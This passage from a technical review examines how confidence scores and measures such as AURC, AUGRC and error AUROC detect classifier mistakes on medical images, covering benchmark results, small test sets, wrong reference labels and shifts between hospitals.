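Jaeger and colleagues (2022) recommended AURC as the main measure. Three of the four researchers on that paper later co-wrote *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024), which argues that AURC puts far too much weight on a few very confident mistakes.

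The cause is the shrinking denominator. At 10% coverage the hospital has accepted one photograph, so a mistake there means a selective risk of 100%, and the same mistake goes on raising the risk at every higher coverage. These are the amounts that a single mistake adds to each average:

| Rank of the mistake | Added to AURC | Added to AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.293 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.110 | 0.07 |
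| 8 | 0.034 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.01 |

In AURC a mistake at the top of the list counts 29 times as much as one at the bottom. In AUGRC it counts ten times as much, and the weight falls by the same amount with each rank. This can lead AURC to prefer a system that is worse by other standards. Traub and colleagues show this with rankings of 20 predictions, but ten are enough:

| | System A | System B |
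|---|---|---|
| Ranks of the mistakes | 1, 9, 10 | 4, 5, 6, 10 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 60% |
| Error AUROC | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| AURC | 0.324 | 0.269 |
| AUGRC | 0.13 | 0.19 |

System A is more accurate and better at ranking its right answers above its wrong ones, yet system B has the better AURC. The same thing happened with real classifiers on CIFAR-10, where Traub and colleagues compared a confidence score that the network learns during training with the entropy from Monte Carlo dropout. The classifier with the learned score had higher accuracy and a better ranking, but the entropy had the better AURC. Four of the 446 mistakes made with the learned score caused the first four peaks in its risk curve. Both methods made their most confident mistakes on photographs that were highly ambiguous or had the wrong label.

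That last detail is a concern in medical imaging because reference diagnoses are often disputed. If the specialists were wrong about the photograph at rank 4 and the classifier was right, their error accounts for 72% of the AURC and 64% of the AUGRC in the ten-image example.

Traub and colleagues' proposed remedy is AUGRC. They argue that selective risk is the right figure for a patient whose result the system has already accepted at a known threshold, since it is the chance that an accepted answer is wrong. Before anyone has chosen a threshold, they consider it more sensible to ask how likely any incoming case is to become a silent failure, and to average that. For a large test set and a classifier with accuracy a, AUGRC has a simple formula:

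AUGRC = (1 − error AUROC) × a (1 − a) + ½ (1 − a)²

AUGRC therefore always improves when either accuracy or error AUROC improves and the other stays the same. When several scores rank the answers of one classifier, a is fixed, and AUGRC puts the scores in exactly the same order as error AUROC. (For the ten photographs the formula gives 0.095 instead of 0.11, because it treats coverage as continuous. The gap closes as the test set grows.)

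This settles much of the dispute, but researchers still can't tell from AUGRC whether a system did well because of its accuracy or its ranking. Two classifiers with an error AUROC of 0.85 have an AUGRC of 0.0185 if they are 90% accurate and 0.0084 if they are 95% accurate. To compare how well scores find mistakes, researchers still need error AUROC, reported alongside accuracy.

AURC's emphasis on confident mistakes can be appropriate. If a hospital planned to accept only the most confident 30% of cases, one in three of the answers it accepted from system A would be wrong, compared with none from system B. System A is better only at 50% coverage or above. A single average can't suit every hospital, and Jaeger and colleagues and Traub and colleagues both accept that a known application may call for a narrower range of coverages.

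### Does the choice of measure change the results?

Traub and colleagues rescored 13 methods from Jaeger and colleagues' benchmark. They drew 500 random resamples of each test set and averaged each method's rank across the resamples. The three best methods changed on five of the six datasets when AUGRC replaced AURC. On the original test images of BREEDS, a set of ordinary photographs, the softmax score from Monte Carlo dropout fell from third place to seventh.

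The only medical dataset was CAMELYON, the collection of pathology images. On its original test images, all 13 methods ranked in the same order under both measures. AUGRC also supported the benchmark's broader conclusion that no method consistently beat the softmax score. The choice of measure seems to matter most when researchers want to pick the best of several methods that perform similarly.

Researchers have not settled on one measure. A year after the critique, a conference paper by Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, still described AURC as the foremost measure for systems that can abstain. Shin and Kim used excess AURC as their main measure for CANARY, AUGRC as supporting evidence and error AUROC only as a check. They call excess AURC comparable across networks of different accuracy, which contradicts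 Cattelan and Silva's objection. The objection does not affect their comparison of CANARY with the softmax score, because both scores ranked the answers of the same network.

Two papers that report AURC may have calculated it differently. Suppose the five most confident answers in the ten-image example all had a score of exactly 1. The hospital could then accept all five or none. Jaeger and colleagues found widely used code that nevertheless ranked tied answers one by one, in whatever order the computer sorted them. The mistake at rank 4 could then land at any rank from 1 to 5, and the AURC could range from 0.13 to 0.34.

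Another program let the risk drop to zero below the lowest coverage that the scores allowed. This makes a method look better than it is when many cases tie for the highest score, as if the hospital could accept fewer than five cases without any risk of error. Jaeger and colleagues' code instead extends the last measured error rate, here 20%, down to zero coverage.

### Missed cancers and false alarms

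All the measures above, in their usual form, count every mistake equally. Suppose one of the three mistakes in the ten-image example is a melanoma that the classifier called a mole, and the other two are moles that it called melanomas. Each measure gives the same result whether the missed melanoma is at rank 4, where most thresholds would accept it, or at rank 10, where almost any threshold would refer it.

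Risk measures can give some mistakes more weight than others. If a missed melanoma counts as ten mistakes and a false alarm as one, AUGRC becomes an average weighted loss per patient. It is 0.74 with the missed melanoma at rank 4 and 0.20 with it at rank 10. Traub and colleagues designed AUGRC to allow such weights and warn that they could make AURC's emphasis on the top of the list even more extreme. Error AUROC can't include weights because it only uses whether an answer is right or wrong. Someone still has to decide how many false alarms should count as much as one missed melanoma, and the ranking of methods may depend on that choice.

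Rare diseases can disappear from an average altogether. Imagine 1,000 photographs that include 20 melanomas. The classifier misses ten of the melanomas and raises 90 false alarms among the moles. Its confidence score puts all the false alarms at the bottom of the list, as it should, but puts the ten missed melanomas at the very top, above every right answer. For anyone hoping to catch missed cancers, this is the worst possible score:

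| Images included | Error AUROC |
|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 0.90 |
| The 980 moles | 1.00 |
| The 20 melanomas | 0.00 |

The overall figure of 0.90 would look good in a paper, and the AUGRC of 0.014 isn't alarming either, since random scores would give 0.05. AURC signals the problem more clearly. Because it weights confident mistakes heavily, it is 0.060, more than halfway from the best possible value of 0.005 to the 0.10 of a random score. But AURC would be just as high if the ten confident mistakes were harmless false alarms. Only separate results for each diagnosis show that the system accepts the missed cancers.

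### Too few mistakes to measure

Reporting results separately for each group requires enough mistakes in each one, and medical test sets are often small. The breast ultrasound collection that Bernhardt and colleagues used has 780 images, labelled normal, benign tumour or malignant tumour. They set aside 20% for testing, or about 156 images. Their ordinary network classified 74% of these correctly, so all its error-detection results depend on about 41 mistakes.

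If a score had an error AUROC of 0.80 on this test set, a standard approximation would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.72 to 0.88, which ranges from mediocre to very good. The share of mistakes that the score misses is even less certain. If 20 of the 41 mistakes went unflagged, that share would be 49%, with an interval of about 34% to 64%. Only some of the 41 mistakes are missed cancers, so an estimate for those alone would be rougher still.

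Comparing two scores on the same images is somewhat easier, because an unusually difficult test set tends to make both perform worse. Retraining the network doesn't show how much the results depend on which patients are in the test set. Bernhardt and colleagues trained most of their models five times and plotted the spread of the results, but this spread only shows how much the results vary between training runs.

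The precision depends mainly on the number of mistakes, so it gets worse as classifiers improve. A network with 95% accuracy would make about eight mistakes on the 156 ultrasound images, and the interval around an error AUROC of 0.80 would be about twice as wide. Bernhardt and colleagues' test set has more than 5,000 abdominal CT images. A classifier with 90% accuracy would make more than 500 mistakes on it, enough to estimate the error AUROC to within about 0.02 or better.

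Small samples can also bias a measure, making it too high or too low on average. Zhou and colleagues compared several formulas for estimating AURC by applying them to small batches of test images and checking the results against the value for the whole test set.

Small test sets remain common. *Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis* (Mosquera Rojas, van der Voort and colleagues, 2026) tested uncertainty scores on a network that predicts two genetic markers and the grade of a brain tumour from MRI scans. The test set had 236 cases, and the classes were highly imbalanced for all three predictions. The study compared Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles and a combination of the two, and found that none was consistently best across tasks and measures. The methods may be about equally good, but a test this small could easily miss a modest difference.

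## Which scores find mistakes best on medical images, and which mistakes do they miss?

The plain softmax score has proved hard to beat on medical images. The main evidence is a 2022 benchmark in which Bernhardt and colleagues compared it with eight other scores, including Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles and TrustScore. Several newer studies have tested other scores and larger networks, but some left the softmax score out of the comparison.

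### Nine scores on six datasets

The benchmark used six collections of images:

| Dataset | Task | Image size (pixels) | Single network | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST | Colon tissue, nine classes | 28 × 28 | 83.8% | 85.3% |
| TissueMNIST | Kidney cells, eight classes | 28 × 28 | 66.3% | 68.2% |
| OrganAMNIST | Organs on abdominal CT, eleven classes | 28 × 28 | 90.2% | 92.1% |
| BUSI | Breast ultrasound, three classes | 224 × 224 | 74.0% | 74.2% |
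| RSNA | Pneumonia on chest X-rays, two classes | 224 × 224 | 0.871 | 0.877 |
| EyePACS | Sight-threatening retinopathy, two classes | 512 × 512 | 0.899 | 0.918 |

The percentages are accuracies. The figures for the last two datasets are AUROCs for telling diseased images from healthy ones, not error AUROCs.

Bernhardt and colleagues used ResNets, a standard family of image networks, with 18 layers for the first four datasets and 50 for the other two. They trained five networks separately and built five ensembles, each from a different set of three. They gave all the networks the same dropout layers. They judged the scores by error AUROC and by the share of mistakes missed at a 20% false-alarm rate.

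No score consistently beat the softmax score, not even those from the methods that needed the most computing. Some did better on one dataset and worse on another. Ensembles performed better than single networks on every dataset, but they were not consistently better at recognising the mistakes they still made. TrustScore did well on four datasets but clearly worse than the softmax score on the kidney cells and chest X-rays. The overall result held when Bernhardt and colleagues tried two other types of network, although they left SWAG, ConfidNet and DUQ out of that check because of the computing they required.

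The softmax score was useful, with an error AUROC above 0.75 on every dataset, but on most of them it still missed many mistakes at a 20% false-alarm rate. In a rough calculation that assumes the scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, an error AUROC of 0.75 still means missing about 46% of the mistakes at that false-alarm rate. The share falls to 27% at an AUROC of 0.85 and 17% at 0.90.

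The network gets 337 of every 1,000 kidney cell images wrong. A score with an error AUROC of 0.75 would catch about 184 of those mistakes and needlessly refer 133 right answers. Of the answers the system still accepted, 22% would be wrong, compared with 34% without referral, which is still too many for a laboratory to want to rely on it.

Half the benchmark's datasets use images of 28 by 28 pixels. They can't be used to test how well scores work on small lesions, because a lesion that covers a few pixels of a full-size scan vanishes at that size. Bernhardt and colleagues defend these datasets by noting that each has more than 5,000 test images and that even simple networks do well on them. PathMNIST's training and test images also come from different clinical centres, so it is not strictly an in-distribution test. The breast ultrasound test set contains only about 41 mistakes, too few to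 separate scores of similar quality.

The chest X-ray and retinal photograph datasets are the most realistic of the six. Both have two classes, so tuning the temperature can't change the softmax ranking. Tuning might have changed the ranking on the other four, but Bernhardt and colleagues did not try it, so their baseline may have been slightly weaker than it could have been. Their claims cover only the scores they tested.

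### Has a newer score done better?

Hauke, Wienholt and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents*, report a small but fairly convincing gain. They trained a vision transformer on 137,593 chest X-rays to identify eight findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around a lung. Each finding is a separate yes-or-no question, so ranking the answers by how far the predicted probability is from 0.5 gives the same order as the softmax score. On 4,000 answers from 500 randomly chosen test cases, this plain score had an error AUROC of 0.74.

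They then ran each image through the network 30 times with dropout switched on and measured how much the probability varied. A simple statistical model that combined this spread with the plain score raised the error AUROC by 0.023 (95% confidence interval 0.014 to 0.033), to 0.77. By the bell-curve estimate, the share of mistakes missed at a 20% false-alarm rate would fall from about 47% to 42%.

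The comparison is fair, because both scores rank the same network's answers and temperature scaling could not have improved the plain one. The result also fits the 2022 benchmark better than it may seem to, because Bernhardt and colleagues replaced the ordinary softmax score with Monte Carlo dropout, while Hauke and colleagues kept that score and added the dropout spread to it. CANARY's small gains on everyday photographs came about in the same way. The chest X-ray result comes from one hospital's images, though, and needs repeating elsewhere.

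Hauke and colleagues also passed the network's output to an agent built on the language model GPT-5.1. For each finding, the agent either accepted the network's answer or ordered a further check, such as a second reading by a radiologist. The agent caught 63% of the mistakes when it received the raw probabilities and spreads, and 79% when the researchers replaced those numbers with a flag that marked each finding as "elevated risk" or "normal".

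On the findings with above-median spread, the share of cases in which the agent accepted a wrong answer fell from 8.5% to 2.7%. Much of this drop came from the agent ordering checks on 84% of these findings instead of 66%. That alone would have lowered the share to about 4% if the accepted answers had been wrong as often as before. The rest came from better choices about which answers to check.

Larger pretrained networks don't seem to have displaced the softmax score either. Tayebi Arasteh, Nebelung and Truhn (2026), in *CANDOR*, studied foundation encoders, which are large networks that developers train once on a big image collection and then reuse with fixed parameters. For each new disease, developers train only a small classifier, known as a head, on the encoder's features. The researchers compared several scores on chest X-rays, averaging over 573 combinations of encoder, finding and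 test site:

| Score | Mean error AUROC |
|---|---|
| Softmax score | 0.868 |
| Disagreement in an ensemble of five | 0.759 |
| Distance to the nearest training images | 0.677 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.659 |

The ensemble might have done better with the softmax score of its averaged output, since disagreement alone doesn't capture ambiguity in the image. The 0.868 probably overstates how well the softmax score detects missed findings, the mistakes that matter most. The heads were set to catch 80% of the images with each finding. In a related test on chest X-rays, a typical head missed 22% of the images with a finding and raised a false alarm on 53% of those without it. If one image in ten has the finding, that makes 22 missed findings and 474 false alarms per 1,000 images, so an error AUROC would mostly measure how well a score detects false alarms.

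Results also varied widely with the type of image. The softmax score's error AUROC was 0.92 for tumours on tissue slides, 0.70 for malignant skin lesions, 0.66 for retinopathy, 0.63 for glaucoma and 0.56 for mammograms, which is hardly better than guessing. Some encoders were trained on images paired with text, but every classification head was binary, so the results don't cover vision-language models that write out a diagnosis.

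### Which kind of uncertainty works better?

Three other recent studies left the plain softmax score out of their main comparisons, so we can't tell from them whether any other score beats it. They are more useful for comparing the other scores with each other.

*CUPID* describes a module that developers attach to a finished classifier. One part of the module estimates how noisy the answer is, which gives the aleatoric score. The other learns to alter the image's features as much as possible while keeping the classifier's output the same. If the output changes anyway, the size of the change is the epistemic score. The paper tested both on a glaucoma dataset with 770 test photographs and on HAM10000, a skin lesion dataset with 1,512:

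| Score | Accuracy, glaucoma | Error AUROC, glaucoma | Accuracy, skin | Error AUROC, skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUPID, aleatoric | 90.9% | 0.870 | 82.1% | 0.769 |
| CUPID, epistemic | 90.9% | 0.769 | 82.1% | 0.855 |
| Rate-in | 90.9% | 0.815 | 82.1% | 0.846 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 92.1% | 0.768 | 76.5% | 0.829 |
| Bayesian neural network | 91.4% | 0.829 | 74.2% | 0.793 |

Rate-in, a version of dropout that adapts the dropout rate to each image, is the fairest comparison with CUPID in the table because both rank the same classifier's answers. The better of CUPID's two scores beat Rate-in by 0.055 on glaucoma but only 0.009 on skin lesions. Even the larger gap is uncertain, because the glaucoma classifier made only about 70 mistakes.

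The main difficulty is knowing in advance which score to use. *CUPID* attributes the switch to the data, because the glaucoma photographs are noisier and the skin dataset, HAM10000, has seven classes that range from 142 to 6,705 images. That may be right, but the two datasets differ in too many ways to establish it. A developer could instead pick the score that works better on validation images, but HAM10000 has only 193 of those, with perhaps 35 mistakes among them.

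Moving the module to an earlier layer of the skin classifier also changed the results. The epistemic score's error AUROC rose from 0.855 to 0.901, but its AURC worsened from 0.047 to 0.058. The classifier made the same mistakes in both cases, so the earlier position must have separated most mistakes from correct answers better while leaving a few more mistakes among the most confident answers.

The brain tumour study by Mosquera Rojas and colleagues found less difference between methods. They trained on 1,466 cases and tested on 236 from two other collections, so this too is not strictly an in-distribution test. The uncertainty score was the entropy of the averaged output, and these were its error AUROCs:

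| Prediction | Error rate with dropout | Monte Carlo dropout | Ensemble of five | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDH mutation | 18% | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| 1p/19q co-deletion | 10% | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Tumour grade | 29% | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |

The confidence intervals are wide (for example, 0.62 to 0.82 for dropout on the IDH mutation). Splitting the dropout entropy into its two parts did not help consistently, and the epistemic part alone was clearly weaker on the co-deletion, at 0.68. The network also outlines the tumour, and Mosquera Rojas and colleagues tried adding the uncertainty of that outline to the score, but this did not help consistently either.

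The result for the co-deletion, a loss of parts of chromosomes 1 and 19 in the tumour cells, is less impressive than it looks. Of the 230 tumours with a known status, 205 did not have it, so a program that always answered "intact" would be right 89% of the time. The network's accuracy was 90%, and its average accuracy over the two classes was 56%. These figures imply that it recognised only about three of the 25 tumours with the co-deletion, so nearly all its mistakes were missed co-deletions. When a classifier almost always gives the same answer, finding its mistakes is practically the same task as finding the condition it misses. The network's AUROC for the co-deletion itself was 0.85, almost identical to its error AUROC.

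A small ultrasound study shows how badly a score can do on mistakes while excelling at something else. Sarafi, Ganitidis and colleagues, in *Comparative assessment of uncertainty-aware deep learning methods for atherosclerosis risk stratification*, a 2025 conference paper, classified ultrasound images of the neck arteries as showing low or high cardiovascular risk. They compared Monte Carlo dropout with an ensemble of three networks:

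| Task | Monte Carlo dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Telling mistakes from right answers (error AUROC) | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| Telling breast ultrasound images from neck images (OOD AUROC) | 0.96 | 0.76 |

A hospital that chose between the two methods by how well they detected the wrong body part would pick the one that could barely detect its own mistakes. The methods used different underlying networks, and the test set had only about 276 images, so the study can't show that dropout itself caused the difference. But *CUPID* found a similar reversal within a single glaucoma classifier. Its aleatoric score was the best at finding mistakes, with an error AUROC of 0.870, but had an OOD AUROC of 0.379 on a separate collection of glaucoma photographs. An AUROC below 0.5 means the score tended to rate the unfamiliar photographs as more certain than the familiar ones.

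### Look-alikes, small lesions and shortcuts

Even the best of these scores misses mistakes that the classifier makes with high confidence. Some of these mistakes are unavoidable. Suppose 2% of skin lesions with a certain harmless appearance are early melanomas. An ideal classifier calls every such lesion a mole with 98% confidence, so among 10,000 of them it misses 200 melanomas. A referral threshold of 0.98 or below refers none of these lesions, and a higher one refers all 10,000. If the photographs are indistinguishable, no score computed from them can separate the melanomas from the moles. That takes other information, such as a biopsy or an earlier photograph that shows whether the lesion has grown.

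Small lesions are a different problem, because the evidence is in the image but may have little effect on the network. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues tested this on retinal photographs in which experts had marked the lesions. They replaced the marked areas with the average pixel value and measured how similar each network's features were before and after, on a scale where 1 means no change in direction. The similarity was 0.94 to 0.97, depending on lesion type, for RETFound, an encoder trained on retinal images, and 0.95 to 0.98 for an untrained network with random parameters.

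If removing a lesion barely changes the features, the head receives almost the same input for a diseased eye as for a healthy one, so it will tend to give both the same answer with about the same confidence. The similarity figures therefore suggest why a missed microaneurysm might come with a high score. They don't prove that the head can't use the lesions, because it may have learned to use a small difference. RETFound did place most photographs with referable retinopathy closer to each other than to healthy ones.

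A 2026 study by Muthyala and colleagues, cited by Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues, traces part of the problem to how encoders summarise an image. Classifiers that used the encoder's single summary of a whole chest X-ray could not detect small artificial marks at all, but when they used only the features from the marked region, they detected both the marks and small lesions. Sharper images may not be enough to fix this. When Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues raised the source resolution from 224 to 512 pixels on a side for two encoders, the separation between chest X-rays with and without a finding improved only slightly for one and hardly at all for the other.

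Shortcuts produce confident mistakes because the network relies on the wrong evidence. For example, doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, a tube that is easy to see on an X-ray. If most training images of collapsed lungs show a drain, a network can do well by learning to detect drains. It will then be confident that a patient with an untreated collapsed lung is healthy, even though untreated patients are the ones who need help. Oakden-Rayner and Carneiro described this kind of misleading cue.

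A confidence score does little to catch mistakes caused by a shortcut, because it is computed from the same features as the diagnosis. If a model relies on drains to detect disease, the absence of a drain makes it both more likely to answer "healthy" and more confident in that answer. An ensemble trained on the same images will probably share the shortcut. To expose the problem, researchers can hide the diseased area and check whether the model still reports the disease. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia et al., 2026) applies this test to models that combine images and text.

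### Images with the wrong neighbours

*CANDOR* mainly studies a more general cause, which is that an encoder may place an image with a disease among images without it. Its test works as follows:

1. Take an image with a finding, such as a collapsed lung, and collect other images from the same site and view. Draw equal numbers with and without the finding.
2. Find the five most similar images in each group, and average their similarity to the first image. Call the averages c⁺ for the group with the finding and c⁻ for the group without.
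3. If c⁻ is larger than c⁺, the image is discordant.

In one example, an X-ray of a collapsed lung had a c⁻ of 0.495 and a c⁺ of 0.290. If the features carried no information about the finding, half of the diseased images would be discordant.

The groups need to be equal in size because a larger group is more likely to contain a close match by chance, and images without a given disease usually outnumber those with it. When the researchers used all available images, between 73% and 93% of the diseased chest X-rays were discordant, depending on the encoder. With equal groups, between 28% and 46% were discordant, and the worst encoder was the network with random parameters.

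Those rates are still high compared with the 5% to 6% that the trained encoders had for closely related bird species. Images that look alike to a person are evidently not always close together for a network, and chest findings seem especially hard to separate.

Heads missed 30% of the discordant chest images and 17% of the other diseased ones. Among images without a finding, the false-alarm rate was 68% for those that lay closer to diseased images and 44% for the rest.

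A little geometry explains how a bad position can lead to a confident mistake. Every linear head has some limit L on how fast its output can change as the features change. If two images' features are a distance d apart, their logits can differ by at most L × d. For features of length 1 with a similarity of c,

d = √(2 − 2c)

At a similarity of 0.95, the distance is 0.32. If a head with L = 5 gives a healthy image a logit of −3, or 95% confidence that the disease is absent, the logit of a diseased image at that distance can be no higher than −3 + 5 × 0.32 = −1.4, so the head must call that patient healthy with at least 80% confidence. A steeper head could separate the two images, as it could any two different points, but closer points require a steeper head.

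A hospital can't tell whether a new image is discordant without knowing the diagnosis, so discordance can't serve directly as a confidence score. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues tried two substitutes. The first looked up the known diagnoses of the nearest training images and gave a high uncertainty score when they were mixed. On chest X-rays its error AUROC was 0.52, barely better than chance. It fails on the cases that matter, because when a diseased image has only healthy neighbours, they all agree and the uncertainty score is zero. The second used the head's own answer in place of the true diagnosis. It reached 0.65, compared with 0.79 for the softmax score on the same images.

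Combining encoders did not solve the problem either. In a sample of 20,000 test X-rays, 263 diseased images were discordant under most of the 11 chest encoders. The researchers combined the 11 heads in several ways:

| Rule | Missed, of the 263 | False alarms on images without the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Typical single head | 43% | 53% |
| Majority vote | 42% | 54% |
| Average probability | 49% | 44% |
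| Positive if any head is positive | 5% | 88% |

Only the last rule caught nearly all of them, because it flagged almost everyone. For almost every pair of chest encoders, the two sets of discordant images overlapped more than expected by chance. Related designs, difficult cases or wrong labels could explain this. Wrong labels could cause overlap because any good encoder will represent a healthy image as healthy, even if experts mistakenly marked it as diseased.

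### When the reference diagnosis is wrong

Errors in the reference labels carry over to the failure labels, which can distort a score's measured error AUROC. Imagine a test in which the reference is wrong for 5% of images, at random, and the classifier chooses between two classes. Its confidence score has a true error AUROC of 0.90:

| True accuracy | Measured accuracy | Apparent mistakes that are really right answers | Measured error AUROC |
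|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 86% | 32% | 0.77 |
| 95% | 90.5% | 50% | 0.70 |

In the first row, out of 1,000 images, the classifier is right on 900, and the reference is wrong on 45 of those. The test counts these 45 as mistakes, along with the 95 real mistakes it detects. There is no reason to expect low confidence on the 45, so a good score looks mediocre. The effect is stronger for the better classifier because it makes fewer real mistakes, so the false ones make up a larger share.

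Real label errors tend to cluster on ambiguous images, where a good confidence score is already low, so they probably do less harm than in this example. But even a small number can distort a result, especially with AURC, which a few confident mistakes can dominate.

Wrong labels also hide real mistakes. In the first row of the table, five of the classifier's 100 mistakes match a wrong label, so the test counts them as right. Few mistakes are hidden this way when label errors are random, but a network trained on the same experts' labels may repeat their errors. If all 50 wrong labels fell on images that the classifier also got wrong, the test would count only 50 mistakes and give an accuracy of 95% instead of 90%. High confidence on the hidden mistakes would also raise the score's measured error AUROC.

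Sometimes a label is wrong only because it is too simple. In Hauke and colleagues' study, radiologists graded chest X-rays on scales of four or five steps, the second of which meant borderline or uncertain. The researchers counted every grade above the lowest as disease, so if the network classifies a borderline heart as normal, that counts as a mistake even though the radiologist had doubts. Some of the mistakes that the study's scores missed may be of this kind.

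Wrong labels can't explain all the discordant images, though. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues repeated their test on 233 X-rays of collapsed lungs in which experts had drawn a box around the affected area, which makes a mistaken label much less likely. With the best encoder, 17% of these images were discordant, compared with 18% of all the images labelled as collapsed lungs.

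## What happens when the hospital, scanner or patients change?

A hospital that buys a finished classifier will often have different equipment and different patients from the ones its developers used. Its images may then differ from the training images in several ways. Image corruption makes a picture worse without changing what it shows, as when a patient moves during a scan or a technician underexposes an X-ray. Covariate shift between sites or disease variants is subtler. Another laboratory may stain its tissue a darker purple, or a clinic may see a form of melanoma that was missing from the training images. A new class is a disease that the classifier cannot name, like the Merkel cell carcinoma in the earlier example. (Strictly speaking, corruption is a covariate shift too, but researchers usually test it separately because they can add it to any image at a chosen strength.)

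Corruption and covariate shift leave some of the classifier's answers right and others wrong, whereas every answer about a new class is wrong.

### Scores from every field in one test

FD-Shifts, the 2022 benchmark by Jaeger and colleagues, tested scores from all the competing research fields under all these changes. It added 15 types of corruption at five strengths to everyday photographs, held back whole groups of images, such as those from one hospital, and tested networks on classes absent from their training data. Some of the new classes resembled the old ones, such as an unknown animal in a set of wildlife photographs, while others were very different, such as house numbers given to a network that classifies animals and vehicles.

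The softmax score, either plain or averaged over dropout samples, was best or close to best on ordinary test images and under every change except new classes. The scores designed for OOD detection were ahead mainly on far-off new classes. These are the error AUROCs for a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100:

| Test images | Softmax score | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.3% | 83.0% |
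| Corrupted | 87.3% | 81.8% |
| Unseen variants of known classes | 81.8% | 57.6% |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 91.9% | 94.3% |
| New classes from TinyImageNet | 89.7% | 94.7% |

(For the third row, the network learned broader classes, with one subtype of each held back.)

Jaeger and colleagues conclude that the OOD methods lose their advantage when the new classes resemble the old ones, but their results for the vision transformer are more mixed. In the four tests with similar new classes, the Mahalanobis distance had the best AURC on three and the worst on the fourth, which used wildlife photographs.

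### A pathology network at a new hospital

The benchmark's CAMELYON images show lymph node tissue, and the network decides whether each one contains tumour. Jaeger and colleagues trained on 302,436 images. They tested on 32,560 from the same hospitals and on 85,054 from a hospital that had supplied none of the training images. In this table, the first figure in each cell is for the original hospitals and the second is for the new one:

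| Score, with a vision transformer | AURC × 1,000 | Accuracy | Error AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | 0.09 → 62.5 | 99.6% → 83.4% | 98.1% → 78.6% |
| Softmax score averaged over dropout samples | 0.05 → 304 | 99.6% → 60.5% | 98.9% → 64.4% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 1.23 → 95.1 | 99.6% → 83.4% | 77.9% → 68.2% |

AURC also reflects lost accuracy, so these increases don't measure the confidence scores alone. At an accuracy of 83.4%, even a perfect ranking would have an AURC of about 15 on this scale, and random scores would have an AURC of 166. The softmax score's 62.5 comes partly from a worse classifier and partly from a worse ranking. With dropout, the classifier got so many images wrong that even a perfect ranking would have an AURC of about 91, which is worse than the 62.5 of the plain classifier with its softmax score.

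A test at the original hospitals would have slightly favoured dropout, with an AURC of 0.05, compared with 0.09 without it. The comparison doesn't prove that dropout sampling caused the collapse, because the dropout network also had a different learning rate. With ResNet-50, an older type of network, the two methods had similar AURCs at the new hospital, 151 with dropout and 143 without.

The Mahalanobis distance measures how unfamiliar an image is. It is easier to compare with the softmax score because the accuracies match, and it was worse than the softmax score at finding mistakes on images from an unfamiliar hospital. This may be because nearly all the new images look somewhat unusual, including those the network gets right.

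Good results at one new site don't reliably carry over to other settings either. With ResNet-50, ConfidNet had the best AURC at the new hospital (132; lower is better). On a comparable change in the wildlife photographs, its AURC was 144, about twice the softmax score's 69.5.

### Four medical tasks

In 2023, Bungert and colleagues ran a similar comparison on medical and biological images. They pooled public datasets and held back part of each one to imitate a change of site or disease variant:

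- For chest X-rays, they combined three large collections and held back all the images from one of them.
- For skin lesions, they held back the images from one of two hospitals. In a separate test, they held back keratosis-like lesions, which are benign, and actinic keratoses, which they counted as malignant.
- For fluorescence microscope images of cells, they held back ten of 51 batches.
- For lung nodules on CT, they held back nodules with spiky edges or, in another test, nodules with an unusual texture.

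They also changed the brightness of the images, blurred them, distorted their shapes and added noise. These were the softmax score's AURCs, as percentages (1% equals 10 on the scale used for CAMELYON):

| Task | Ordinary images | Corrupted | New site or batch | New disease variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 15.3 | 18.6 | 23.1 | – |
| Skin lesions | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 49.3 |
| Cell microscopy | 13.3 | 55.6 | 32.4 | – |
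| Lung nodules | 6.7 | 8.2 | – | 12.1 |

The skin classifier performed well after a change of hospital but failed on the unfamiliar variants. Random confidence scores have an AURC equal to the error rate, so an AURC of 49.3% means that the classifier misclassified at least about half of these lesions, unless its scores ranked them worse than chance. The best of the nine scores lowered the AURC to only 45.5%.

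None of the nine scores reliably prevented silent failures, and none of the specialised methods beat the softmax baselines across the full range of changes. Bungert and colleagues judged the rate of silent failures too high for clinical use in three of the four tasks. They rated the softmax score averaged over dropout samples best overall, but its lead was small. On chest X-rays from a new source, for example, its AURC was 22.1%, compared with 23.1% for the plain softmax score. On skin lesions the two scores had identical AURCs in every test, so dropout sampling apparently had no effect on that network.

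A method could also do well under one version of a change and poorly under another. One score that the network learns during training beat all the others when the held-back skin images came from Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York, but did poorly when they came from Hospital Clínic in Barcelona. Dropout sampling made results worse on darkened chest X-rays and better on brightened ones. A hospital therefore can't assume that the best score at another new site will also be the best for its own patients.

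### What the confident mistakes looked like

To look for causes, Bungert and colleagues built a tool that compresses a network's features into a three-dimensional map, where similar images lie close together. It also displays the mistakes the classifier made with the highest confidence.

In many of these cases, the image resembled the wrong class. Some malignant lesions from Memorial Sloan Kettering were smaller, brighter and rounder than those in the training set, and they appeared among the benign lesions on the map. Benign lesions among the unfamiliar variants had the rough skin and irregular shapes of the malignant training images. Brightening a photograph of a malignant lesion made the skin look smoother and therefore more benign, and brightening a CT image reduced the contrast between a nodule and its surroundings.

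Some confident mistakes occurred without any shift. For example, one malignant lesion lay deep among the benign ones, which Bungert and colleagues attribute to either a rare subtype or a wrong label. On chest X-rays, they could see that the new images were blurrier, but they could not tell how the blur affected particular diseases without a clinician's help.

These are selected examples, and nobody counted how many mistakes had each cause. But they suggest that a better formula for the confidence score might not help, because it would use the same features that misled the classifier.

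### High confidence about unseen classes

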